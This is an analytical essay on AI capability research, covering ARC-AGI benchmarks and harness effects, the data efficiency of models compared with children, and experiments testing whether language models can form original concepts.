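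Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which have since solved nearly all of it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models with only pretraining still did poorly on it in March 2026, after years of growth in parameters and data. The paper argues that these models can only memorise and interpolate, and can't handle a task unlike any they have seen. That claim is a little too strong, since GPT-4 decoded some of McCoy and colleagues' shuffled sentences. But these results are good evidence that scaling pretraining was not enough for these puzzles, and that models solved them because of a change of method.

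ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the originals. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, using a 4-billion-parameter model, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. Scores for general-purpose models rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months.

More computation per answer probably explains some of this rise, because reasoning models write out and check possible rules before they answer. Practice on similar puzzles may also explain some of it. A company can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, train it on the verified solutions, and repeat the process. After millions of rounds, the private test puzzles would be fairly similar to some the model had seen. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with the leading models, deliberately or by accident.

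Its published evidence for this is weak. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colours ARC files assign to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen ARC data, but the public puzzles and their file format are widely available online, so this doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of similar puzzles.

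Some very small models show how well a model can do with practice on the puzzles alone. Cognizant's 75-million-parameter network, trained from scratch on ARC data in a few hours, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, which scored 44% and 7%. Neither network had read any web text, so a model that scores high on ARC-AGI-1 may have no broader ability at all. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that training on the public puzzles alone isn't enough to reach 92.5%. The large models must also have had better reasoning, far more practice puzzles or both, but their scores don't show how much each contributed.

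### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells and can press five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and they tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. As one check, they considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran a million steps of random play to make sure nobody could get past any level after the first by luck.

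The score depends on how many actions a player needs, a measure meant to capture how much experience it takes to learn the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule at launch. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for the level is

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The person's number of actions, *h*, came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that people have solved every one, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

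The best model scored 0.37% at the launch in March 2026, though ARC Prize gave the figure as 0.50% in its revised April paper. The squared penalty makes the models' performance look worse than it is, but it can't explain all of the failure. ARC Prize planned to stop each run at five times the human number of actions, and a level completed just within that limit would still earn 4%. If it applied the limit to these runs, the models completed less than a quarter of the levels, even allowing for the extra weight given to later levels.

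### Memory, computation and practice

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

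GPT-6 Astra also did much better with such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which by then let a model carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% on a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two models released in the same year.

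A harness can give a model more important help than memory. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had built by hand for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built that harness had supplied much of the understanding. Memory only preserves what the model has worked out for itself, and human players also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is therefore better for comparing models with each other, but the one with memory is arguably fairer for comparing them with people. Memory alone doesn't explain Astra's success, since Sol had similar features when it scored 38.3%.

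More reasoning per move helped on the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at its low setting and 62.7% at its maximum. When its reasoning was preserved, the setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The runs still cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Counting actions leaves out this difference in cost, so a system that thinks at great length about each move can look like a very efficient learner. How efficient a system is under Chollet's definition therefore depends a good deal on which resource is measured.

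Astra learned faster than people by ARC Prize's chosen measure, the number of actions used. At its maximum setting with preserved reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level. Astra also kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

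Practice on similar games is the hardest explanation to rule out. The test games are private, but 25 others are public, and a company could produce thousands more in the same format. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this kind of training for the earlier versions, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did it. This matters because the paper also claims that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to knowledge of a subject. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Astra's success in games that need almost no knowledge would be strong evidence against that claim if OpenAI gave it no special practice, but very weak evidence if Astra had seen thousands of similar games.

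### How ARC Prize and Benson-Tilsen would read the result

Chollet and his colleagues said in advance how they would interpret a high score, which makes their interpretation more credible. When models still scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). ARC Prize said at the launch that solving the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. It now calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

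The competition's organisers were less successful at predicting what the test would require. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that success would need new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. They had also written in ARC Prize (2025) that AGI still needed new ideas. Within about six months of the launch, models had acquired at least the abilities that the games measure. The only improvement whose cause is public, the tripling of Sol's score, came from ordinary engineering, using two settings that OpenAI already had in its products. OpenAI may have changed other things for Astra, but they can't have included an idea that takes decades to find.

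Benson-Tilsen's objection to short tasks with clear feedback also applies to ARC-AGI-3, although the player has to discover what counts as success. In their 2025 dialogue, Demski asked him whether a benchmark of analogies, perhaps like ARC-AGI, could capture what he thought was missing. As part of his answer, Benson-Tilsen gave a marker based on the amount of training data. He didn't expect any language model in the next few years to match the models of that time using 300 times less data.

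### What people and models read

A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, according to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times that total.

Children learn to talk from much less data. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day would hear 105 million words by the age of four. Its author considers that absurdly high and thinks the true number is probably 10 to 100 times lower, or 1 to 10 million.

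These comparisons leave out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including sensory experience would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would remove most of the difference. But he argues that blind and deaf people miss much of this experience and are just as intelligent. This shows that no single sense is essential, but sensory experience in general could still matter, since a blind child learns about objects by handling them.

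The difference might also shrink as models grow, since larger models learn more from the same text, but the Chinchilla law puts a limit on how much this can help. If the exponents in its terms for parameters and data are both about 0.35, the two terms are equal when a company has divided its computing power in the best way. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be twice as large for the same loss. The amount of data it needs would then fall by a factor of

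$$2^{1/0.35} \approx 7$$

Patel uses the original constants and gets about 10. Both factors are tiny compared with 50,000. The calculation extends the law far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to, and it assumes the training method stays the same. But if it is even roughly right, building a model that learns from as little text as a person does would take a new idea about training, not just a larger network.

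Patel thinks the same inefficiency affects skills that companies add after pretraining. Each new skill takes hundreds of human experts or more, who write examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. He also doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks most of their progress has come from broader and better data.

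This may not matter much commercially, because a company can train a model once, however wastefully, and spread the cost over billions of conversations. It matters more for human-level AI, which must be able to learn new kinds of work.

### BabyLM and the marker for data reduction

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. The results help show whether present methods could manage with much less data. The winning entry in 2024, GPT-BERT, combined next-word prediction with filling in missing words. Entrants also train their models on the same text many times, and those who used more computing power generally did better. Repetition and computation can therefore replace some of the data that large models use.

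Demski says BabyLM changed his mind. He had thought transformers might be unable to represent human concepts, so that they had to memorise many cases where a person could learn one generalisation. If so, no transformer should have been able to learn language well from as little text as a child gets. But the entrants reached roughly GPT-2's level, with some changes to the network and repeated training. Because their budgets were so small, Demski thinks a company making a serious effort might reach GPT-4's level or higher. He suspects companies use so much data mainly because collecting it has been the easiest way to improve their models.

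Benson-Tilsen replied that the BabyLM models do much worse than current ones, so he didn't see the point. Both are partly right. The result refutes the claim that transformers can't learn grammar from as many words as a human learns from. But GPT-2 was a weak model, and most of what people now value in language models appeared only with larger ones. Also, no learner can extract facts about tax law from 100 million words that don't mention it, so a fair test would have to separate what a model knows from how well it learns and reasons.

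The marker of 300 times less data deals with part of this problem by allowing far more text than a person reads. For a frontier model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, it would leave 33 to 330 billion, enough to cover a wide range of subjects. Benson-Tilsen later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times, and explained that he really meant a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by the age of 40. Someone who read a 100,000-word book every week for 30 years would read about 156 million words. Ten times that is about 1.6 billion, at least 6,000 times less than a frontier model's training data. The book version is therefore much harder to meet than the 300-times version, and a result between the two would probably start an argument about which one he had meant.

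He has also said that some ways of meeting the number wouldn't count. For example, a developer could train a small model on a large model's internal activity and report that the small model had used very little data, but the large model would already have done the learning.

None of the results described here meets the marker. The BabyLM models train on few enough words but fall far short of current performance. The small ARC networks of 2026 are impressively efficient, but they do only one kind of puzzle, and Vakde presents his network as an attempt to find the limits of present methods. A company might have come closer without publishing the result. Benson-Tilsen says that a clear success would surprise and worry him but wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI was near. He also doesn't take the present need for data as strong evidence that AGI is far away.

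### Evolution's contribution

A common objection to all these comparisons is that children don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model begins with random parameters. Pretraining might then correspond to evolution as well as to childhood, so it would be unfair to compare all the pretraining data with a child's experience alone.

Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the results of such training. It contains about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% or 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning, including what the brain should treat as an error, and that the brain's connections form during a person's life. The genome can't contain anything like a pretrained network, but it can still contain a good deal of useful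 structure, since a short program can have complicated effects.

If evolution's contribution was a compact and very efficient way of learning, the comparison with children is unfair as a contest, but it still shows that such a method exists and that AI researchers don't yet have it. This is close to what Benson-Tilsen means by missing algorithmic ideas. Alternatively, researchers may not need to find the method, because brute-force pretraining on enough text, which a company has to pay for only once, may produce a good learner.

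In that case, a pretrained model should be able to learn new things about as quickly as an adult. Astra's results show that a model can do this for a game that people learn in a few minutes, if OpenAI didn't train it on many similar games. A profession takes people years to learn, and for skills on that scale the companies still pay for hundreds of experts.

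## Tests of whether models form new ideas

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but people had designed those games around simple ideas, such as objects and movement, that any large model already has. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models can form such ideas on their own. If they can, he loses one of his main reasons for thinking that important insights are missing. Otherwise, they may still solve more and more problems, but only with concepts that people have supplied.

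### A child and a chair

In his 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says a person can get an idea by copying it or by originating it. He thinks young children mostly learn the second way. For example, they come to think of certain objects as chairs largely by themselves, then attach the word "chair" to the concept. He calls such ideas "originary", and forming a concept this way is original concept formation. In his view, language models and image generators don't do it.

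A concept can be original in Benson-Tilsen's sense even if other people already have it. A child who comes to understand chairs has formed an original concept, even though billions of people understood chairs first. Nearly every child therefore does what Benson-Tilsen is asking for, although very few adults ever invent a concept that nobody has had before.

Novelty is also easier to produce than it sounds. Someone asked Benson-Tilsen whether he would be surprised if a model solved a mathematical problem by introducing a useful new definition. He answered that a short program could print definitions from a template, each describing a space in which every subset with one property also has another. Given a list of 100 properties, it would print 9,900 definitions. He guessed that some would be new and useful, but the program would only have recombined ideas from its list. He would have been impressed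 if a language model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

Other people think creativity is mostly recombination. One commenter told Benson-Tilsen that very intelligent people can handle more complexity at once, have better building blocks and search more efficiently for the useful ones. The commenter thought that models already had roughly the tools of a moderately intelligent person, but were still poor at noticing when their own thinking had become superficial and at pursuing a plan for a long time. In the commenter's view, more varied training might fix both problems.

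Benson-Tilsen replied that differences between people reveal little about what matters in human intelligence, because nearly all children have nearly all of it. He thinks people underestimate how much a child does to build its picture of the world.

These two views are closer than they sound. A person with 10,000 concepts could combine them into about 50 million pairs or 167 billion triples, almost all of them useless. Anyone who thinks creativity is combination has to explain how people find the good combinations so quickly. The commenter suspected that Benson-Tilsen would call this efficient search the missing part. If so, the two disagree mainly about whether more training of the current kind will produce it.

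Another commenter questioned whether the ability to form new concepts matters much, since people rarely invent powerful concepts and a system could accomplish a great deal by using existing ones well. Benson-Tilsen answered that models don't use existing concepts well either. The ability matters for human-level AI because such a system has to learn new kinds of work, and a new field often begins without the concepts it needs.

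### How far existing knowledge reaches

TJ, who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, suggested that language models could work out the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from combining things people already know. Demski thinks a model that did this would answer questions better than any human expert, and might well be dangerous, even if it lacked the creativity that Benson-Tilsen attributes to people. He doesn't think present models can do it.

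Demski also describes a larger "inductive closure", which adds whatever someone could infer from examples. A system would deduce everything it could, infer general rules from the results, and then start again. If $K_0$ is what people know now, *D* adds every deduction and *I* adds every rule that the examples support, the process is

$$K_{n+1} = I(D(K_n))$$

Induction can go wrong, however, so a false rule from one round would produce false deductions in the next unless someone tested it.

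A conclusion can follow logically from what people already know and still be extremely hard to find. Every provable theorem, including those that may take centuries to prove, follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. A new definition doesn't change what follows from the axioms, but it can shorten a proof that would otherwise be unmanageable. A model may therefore need new concepts even to reach conclusions that existing knowledge implies.

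Demski argues that each stage of training raises the limit on how good a model's answers can be, but this argument doesn't address where the model's concepts come from. In practice, training on human preferences falls short of its limit, because people often give feedback in a hurry and the reward model learns their judgement imperfectly. A program that checks answers can reinforce a useful new concept, but only after the model has come up with it.

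In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that discovery requires abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain something, as well as deduction and induction. His example is general relativity. Einstein couldn't have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms, and he had too little data to infer them by induction. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly do the deductive work if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But he considers it "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions and proposes models that simulate the physical world. His case study supports the claim that great discoveries need more than generalising from data, but it is much weaker evidence that a language model could never guess a premise and then test what follows from it.

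Demski cites *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, as evidence that models can already do some induction. As he describes it, the researchers trained language models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, and the models could sometimes write the function's code. For example, a model trained on *f*(2) = 7, *f*(5) = 16 and *f*(10) = 31 might write a program that multiplies by 3 and adds 1. Demski takes this as a sign that models have a little creativity and that it should grow as they get larger.

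Benson-Tilsen thinks this misses the important part, because a model that already has multiplication and addition is only learning which of its existing ideas the label *f* refers to, much as a child who already has the concept of a chair learns the word for it. He is right that the example needs no new building blocks. But a child presumably builds the concept of a chair from earlier ideas too, such as sitting and support, and Benson-Tilsen gives no rule for when a combination becomes a concept of its own.

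*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an experiment with a less encouraging result. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravitation. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Such data are more than enough to infer Newton's law from, so a model can evidently learn from examples without finding the idea that unifies them.

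Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect models to learn how to form concepts from human writing either, because so little of the process is written down. He regards Pólya, Hadamard and Gromov, who wrote about how mathematicians think, as rare exceptions. Most people couldn't record the process even if they wanted to, just as nobody can tell by introspection how many hours a brain cell takes to grow new branches after they learn something.

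This objection applies mainly to training by imitation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could make a model better at something nobody has written down. But it can take years to find out whether a concept was worth having, so a program can't judge the concept soon enough to reward the model for it.

### Removing angular momentum

Benson-Tilsen once proposed a direct test. Experimenters would train a language model on text that covered momentum and rotation but never mentioned angular momentum. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. He said correct answers would surprise and impress him. He guessed that models could already infer a concept such as "red and smaller than a microwave" from two lists of objects. That concept only combines two familiar ones, whereas he considered angular momentum something new.

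The angular momentum of an object at position **r** with momentum **p** is

$$\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$$

The symbol × stands for the cross product, a way of multiplying two directed quantities. If the only force on the object points towards the centre, **L** stays constant. Suppose a puck circles at 2 metres per second on a string 1 metre long, and someone slowly pulls the string in to half a metre. The puck speeds up to 4 metres per second, because its distance from the centre multiplied by its momentum must stay the same. Someone who looked only at the puck's speed and energy, which both change, would miss this rule.

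A commenter later predicted that a near-future reasoning model would pass this test. The commenter expected that, after working through several such problems, the model would identify **r** × **p** as a recurring expression and could then use it in new ones. Benson-Tilsen replied that this wouldn't surprise him very much and that his example had been underspecified and confused.

It is hard to decide what to remove from the training text. People had worked out angular momentum in great detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product. If the training text includes the cross product, the model may only have to try a short formula on two familiar quantities to find angular momentum. If the experimenters remove it, they presumably also have to remove every later idea whose definition uses angular momentum. The model might then fail because so much physics is missing. Benson-Tilsen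 came to think that most concepts are large and "smeared out" over intellectual history, with no clear boundaries.

He was right to withdraw the example, but his claim is now harder to test. He also now thinks that models may show a partial form of original concept formation, because parts of the process could have quick feedback. A single modest example therefore would not refute his claim, but the claim is also less definite.

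A more drastic proposal avoids the boundary problem by giving a system only the axioms of set theory, without any human proofs or definitions, and having it try to solve competition problems. Benson-Tilsen said success would be "really crazy to see", provided the designers hadn't built much human mathematics into the system. He would be less sure what to conclude if it solved only a few problems, since some might need surprisingly few new concepts.

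### Making a model forget an algorithm

Training a large model from scratch without a concept is very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the concept from a trained model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a scientific result, along with anything that would reveal it, and testing whether the model can derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 20 famous algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

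To make a model forget an algorithm, the researchers asked it about the algorithm and rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about it. The training used the same kind of group-average formula as DeepSeek's. They then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit that only an efficient method could meet. The model could run code, and after each failed submission a copy of the model tried to diagnose the mistake. For each algorithm, the model made 128 attempts with no hints, 128 with a general hint and 128 with step-by-step instructions. The table gives some of the success rates for Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three models.

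| Algorithm | What it does | No hints | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Gives common symbols shorter codes | 99.2% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest routes in a network | 88.3% | 100% |
| Euclidean | Finds the largest number that divides two others | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Moore vote | Finds the majority item in a list | 0% | 87.5% |
| Strassen | Multiplies grids of numbers with fewer multiplications | 0% | 88.3% |
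| Hungarian | Assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost | 0% | 17.2% |

Without hints, the three models recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms between them, and these tended to have a simple structure or central idea. With step-by-step instructions, two of the models each recovered all 20 at least once, so they could often carry out ideas they hadn't thought of. Feedback on failed attempts made one model more reliable on algorithms it could already recover, raising its average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the number it could recover stayed at ten.

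Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as roughly an upper limit on the models' ability to invent, because the models may have retained some knowledge of the algorithms. This is a real concern with Dijkstra's algorithm, which all three models had forgotten least. Gemma still revealed it in about a quarter of its answers to the test questions. The problem statement also gave the models an assurance that Dijkstra lacked, because it requested a method with a particular running time and so implied that one existed.

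But unlearning can also make a model look less inventive than it is. After Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, its accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 53.3%, so it may have never recovered the algorithm without hints partly because it had lost more general skills. That can't be the whole explanation, because another model also never recovered the algorithm without hints, even though its competition accuracy hardly fell.

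In a milder version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' memories intact and only prevented them from writing words in the algorithm's name. Across four models, the average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models depend too much on familiar names, although the models still solved an average of 92.5% of the problems at least once. This is better evidence about how models retrieve knowledge than about whether they can invent. The unlearning results are more relevant to invention, but they come from models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

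### Models trained on old text

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested a simpler way to remove a concept. He proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A cutoff date removes the concept along with everything people later built on it, so nobody has to decide what counts as part of the concept.

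*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably remove that knowledge. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two explanations was a reinterpretation, meaning a new way of understanding existing results. Three of the episodes came from the history of science, such as relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, and the experimenters constructed two others as controls. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when it could see the names involved, but in only 48% when neutral labels replaced them, where guessing would give 50%. Without the names, it still got relativity right every time, probably because it recognised the formula, but it was right in only 17 of 48 trials on the other four episodes. This was a small test of one model,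 but it shows that a model can seem to recognise a conceptual advance when it is only remembering which side won.

Several groups have therefore trained models on old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether similar models could learn to program in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later. They gave each model some example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct answers were simple one-line programs or small changes to an example.

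In the most interesting success, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model with only a 1% chance of making this change on each attempt would have a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. They also say that this ability improves slowly with scale and still needs to improve a lot.

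Old text is hard to keep free of later knowledge, because books are reprinted with modern introductions and libraries record wrong dates. Talkie's training text was meant to end in 1930, but its answers include later facts, such as Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its developers also used modern Claude models to train it for conversation, which could have added later knowledge. A failure to form a later idea is therefore more convincing evidence than a success, which might come from a misdated document.

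Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used stricter precautions for TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. They filtered 54 billion tokens of text to remove modern additions. To train the model to follow instructions, they used sample answers drawn from old documents, containing only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. They tested the model's language skills and knowledge of historical events, but not its ability to make discoveries.

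A model that knows nothing about the present can appear to form new concepts. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on text from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". The model applied a Victorian idea to an unknown word. It had no way to learn what a computer does, so it could hardly have formed the concept.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt to repeat Einstein's discoveries. As 张 reports, he trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which helped lead to general relativity. When he described how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea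 of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it and failed most of the time.

The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes another model with a 1900 cutoff, trained with reinforcement learning to reason about such contradictions. It scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, although a later version did better. If the grading relies on knowledge of modern physics, the rewards can teach a model which kinds of answer sound right, so a higher score needn't mean the model is closer to forming the concept by itself. Einstein also had to decide which problems were important, and the model skips part of that work when the puzzling observations are chosen for it.

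These failures are weak evidence about what larger models could do. The models trained on old text seem to be roughly at GPT-2's level, and nobody would have expected GPT-2 to discover relativity, even if it had been trained on the whole web. Luo and colleagues found that talkie scored 55.8% on a set of easy school science questions and TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, compared with 50.8% for the largest version of GPT-2 and 77.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025. Some of the questions may assume knowledge that people didn't have in 1913 or 1930, which could have lowered the old-text models' scores.

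Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Frontier models train on tens or hundreds of times as much. A fair version of Hassabis's test may therefore not be possible until models can learn much more from less text, which is one of the abilities Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing.

### Solved problems and new concepts

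Unsolved problems offer another test, because a model can't copy an answer that nobody has found. But some discoveries only require a good guess among possibilities that people have already defined. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied discoveries of this kind in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA with particular effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

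They found that models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. This fits an old statistical idea. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 150 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list, there is roughly a 15% chance that the next bird will be from a species not on it. Many single sightings suggest that there is a lot left to see, and a well-calibrated model should give a similar share of its probability to unseen facts. Some of those will be false. If a fraction γ of the plausible new claims that a model makes are true, then

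$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected false claims}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

If a quarter of the model's claims are true, it makes three false claims for every discovery. These experiments show that a model can go beyond the facts in its training data, but not that it can form a new concept, because the experimenters had already defined what counts as a formula and which properties matter.

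*InquiTree* (2026) used 30 scientific papers to test agents that carry out longer research tasks, and reports that they falter on papers published after their knowledge cutoff. It treats those papers as a stand-in for new problems, but only an approximate one, since a recent paper may use old ideas.

Benson-Tilsen has set a much higher standard. He would think human-level AI was substantially nearer if a model made new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needed them. He also roughly agreed with a commenter who suggested looking for useful new concepts that a substantial share of a field adopts. He allowed for minor cases in which a language model helped somebody find a concept.

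The most impressive results so far are in mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that frontier models helped find a counterexample in 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain functions have inverses. They also cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which a model helped construct a fluid flow that breaks down after a finite time. Both results answer questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely. Finding the answers may have required new ideas, but we can't tell from the answers alone.

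Benson-Tilsen expects AI to do very impressive things on problems he calls highly algebraic, where the hard part is manipulating concepts that people already have. He admits that he can't reliably tell in advance how algebraic a problem is, so the number of problems AI has solved doesn't measure how many new concepts it has formed.

The strongest candidate for a new concept comes from May 2026, when an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. Mullainathan also says that the system combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap. The result supports Demski's view that models have some creativity, and it resembles the partial concept formation that Benson-Tilsen had come to expect.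 A few small abstractions in one proof are still far fewer than a human scientist produces over a career.

A fixed set of problems gives a better idea of the success rate than a list of successes, because it also includes the failures. On a set of 68 open Erdős problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) within a fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) over all attempts. Even two is notable, because people had not solved any of these problems, but the test doesn't measure whether the model formed new concepts.

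In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the theorem is interesting or that its definitions will be useful to others. The model produced manuscripts faster than any mathematician could, but to meet Benson-Tilsen's standard, it would also have to produce concepts that mathematicians choose to use.

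In the laboratory sciences, it can be hard to establish whose idea a discovery was. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen, which had studied the system for four years, said it had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude started from those findings, the discovery is poor evidence that it can form original concepts, however useful its analysis was.

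In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI research more directly by giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and a rejected paper could still contain a new concept. But the result shows that agents can do the engineering in a research project without succeeding at the rest of it.

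None of these results meets Benson-Tilsen's standard, although the most recent ones are too new to have met its adoption requirement. Mathematicians learn whether a definition is worth keeping by using it in other proofs, and they have had only about five months to do that with the abstractions from the Erdős result.

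## What scaling has shown about earlier theories of intelligence

Long before large language models, linguists, philosophers and AI researchers had theories about what a mind needs to speak, reason or understand. Some said it needs an inborn grammar, while others said it needs symbols, hand-written common sense or a body. If they were right, builders of human-level AI would have to supply these things. Researchers can use language models to test some of these theories, but the results prove less than people on either side often claim.

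A working system can refute a claim that some component is necessary for an ability. An aeroplane shows that flight doesn't require flapping wings, but it is no evidence about how birds fly. To refute the claim, the system must really have the ability and lack the component, and it must work under the circumstances the claim was about. If a network develops the component during training, it refutes only the claim that someone has to build the component in.

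A theory is tested only where it made a prediction in advance. If *T* is the theory, *U* a rival and *R* the result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(T\mid R)}{P(U\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid T)}{P(R\mid U)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(U)}$$

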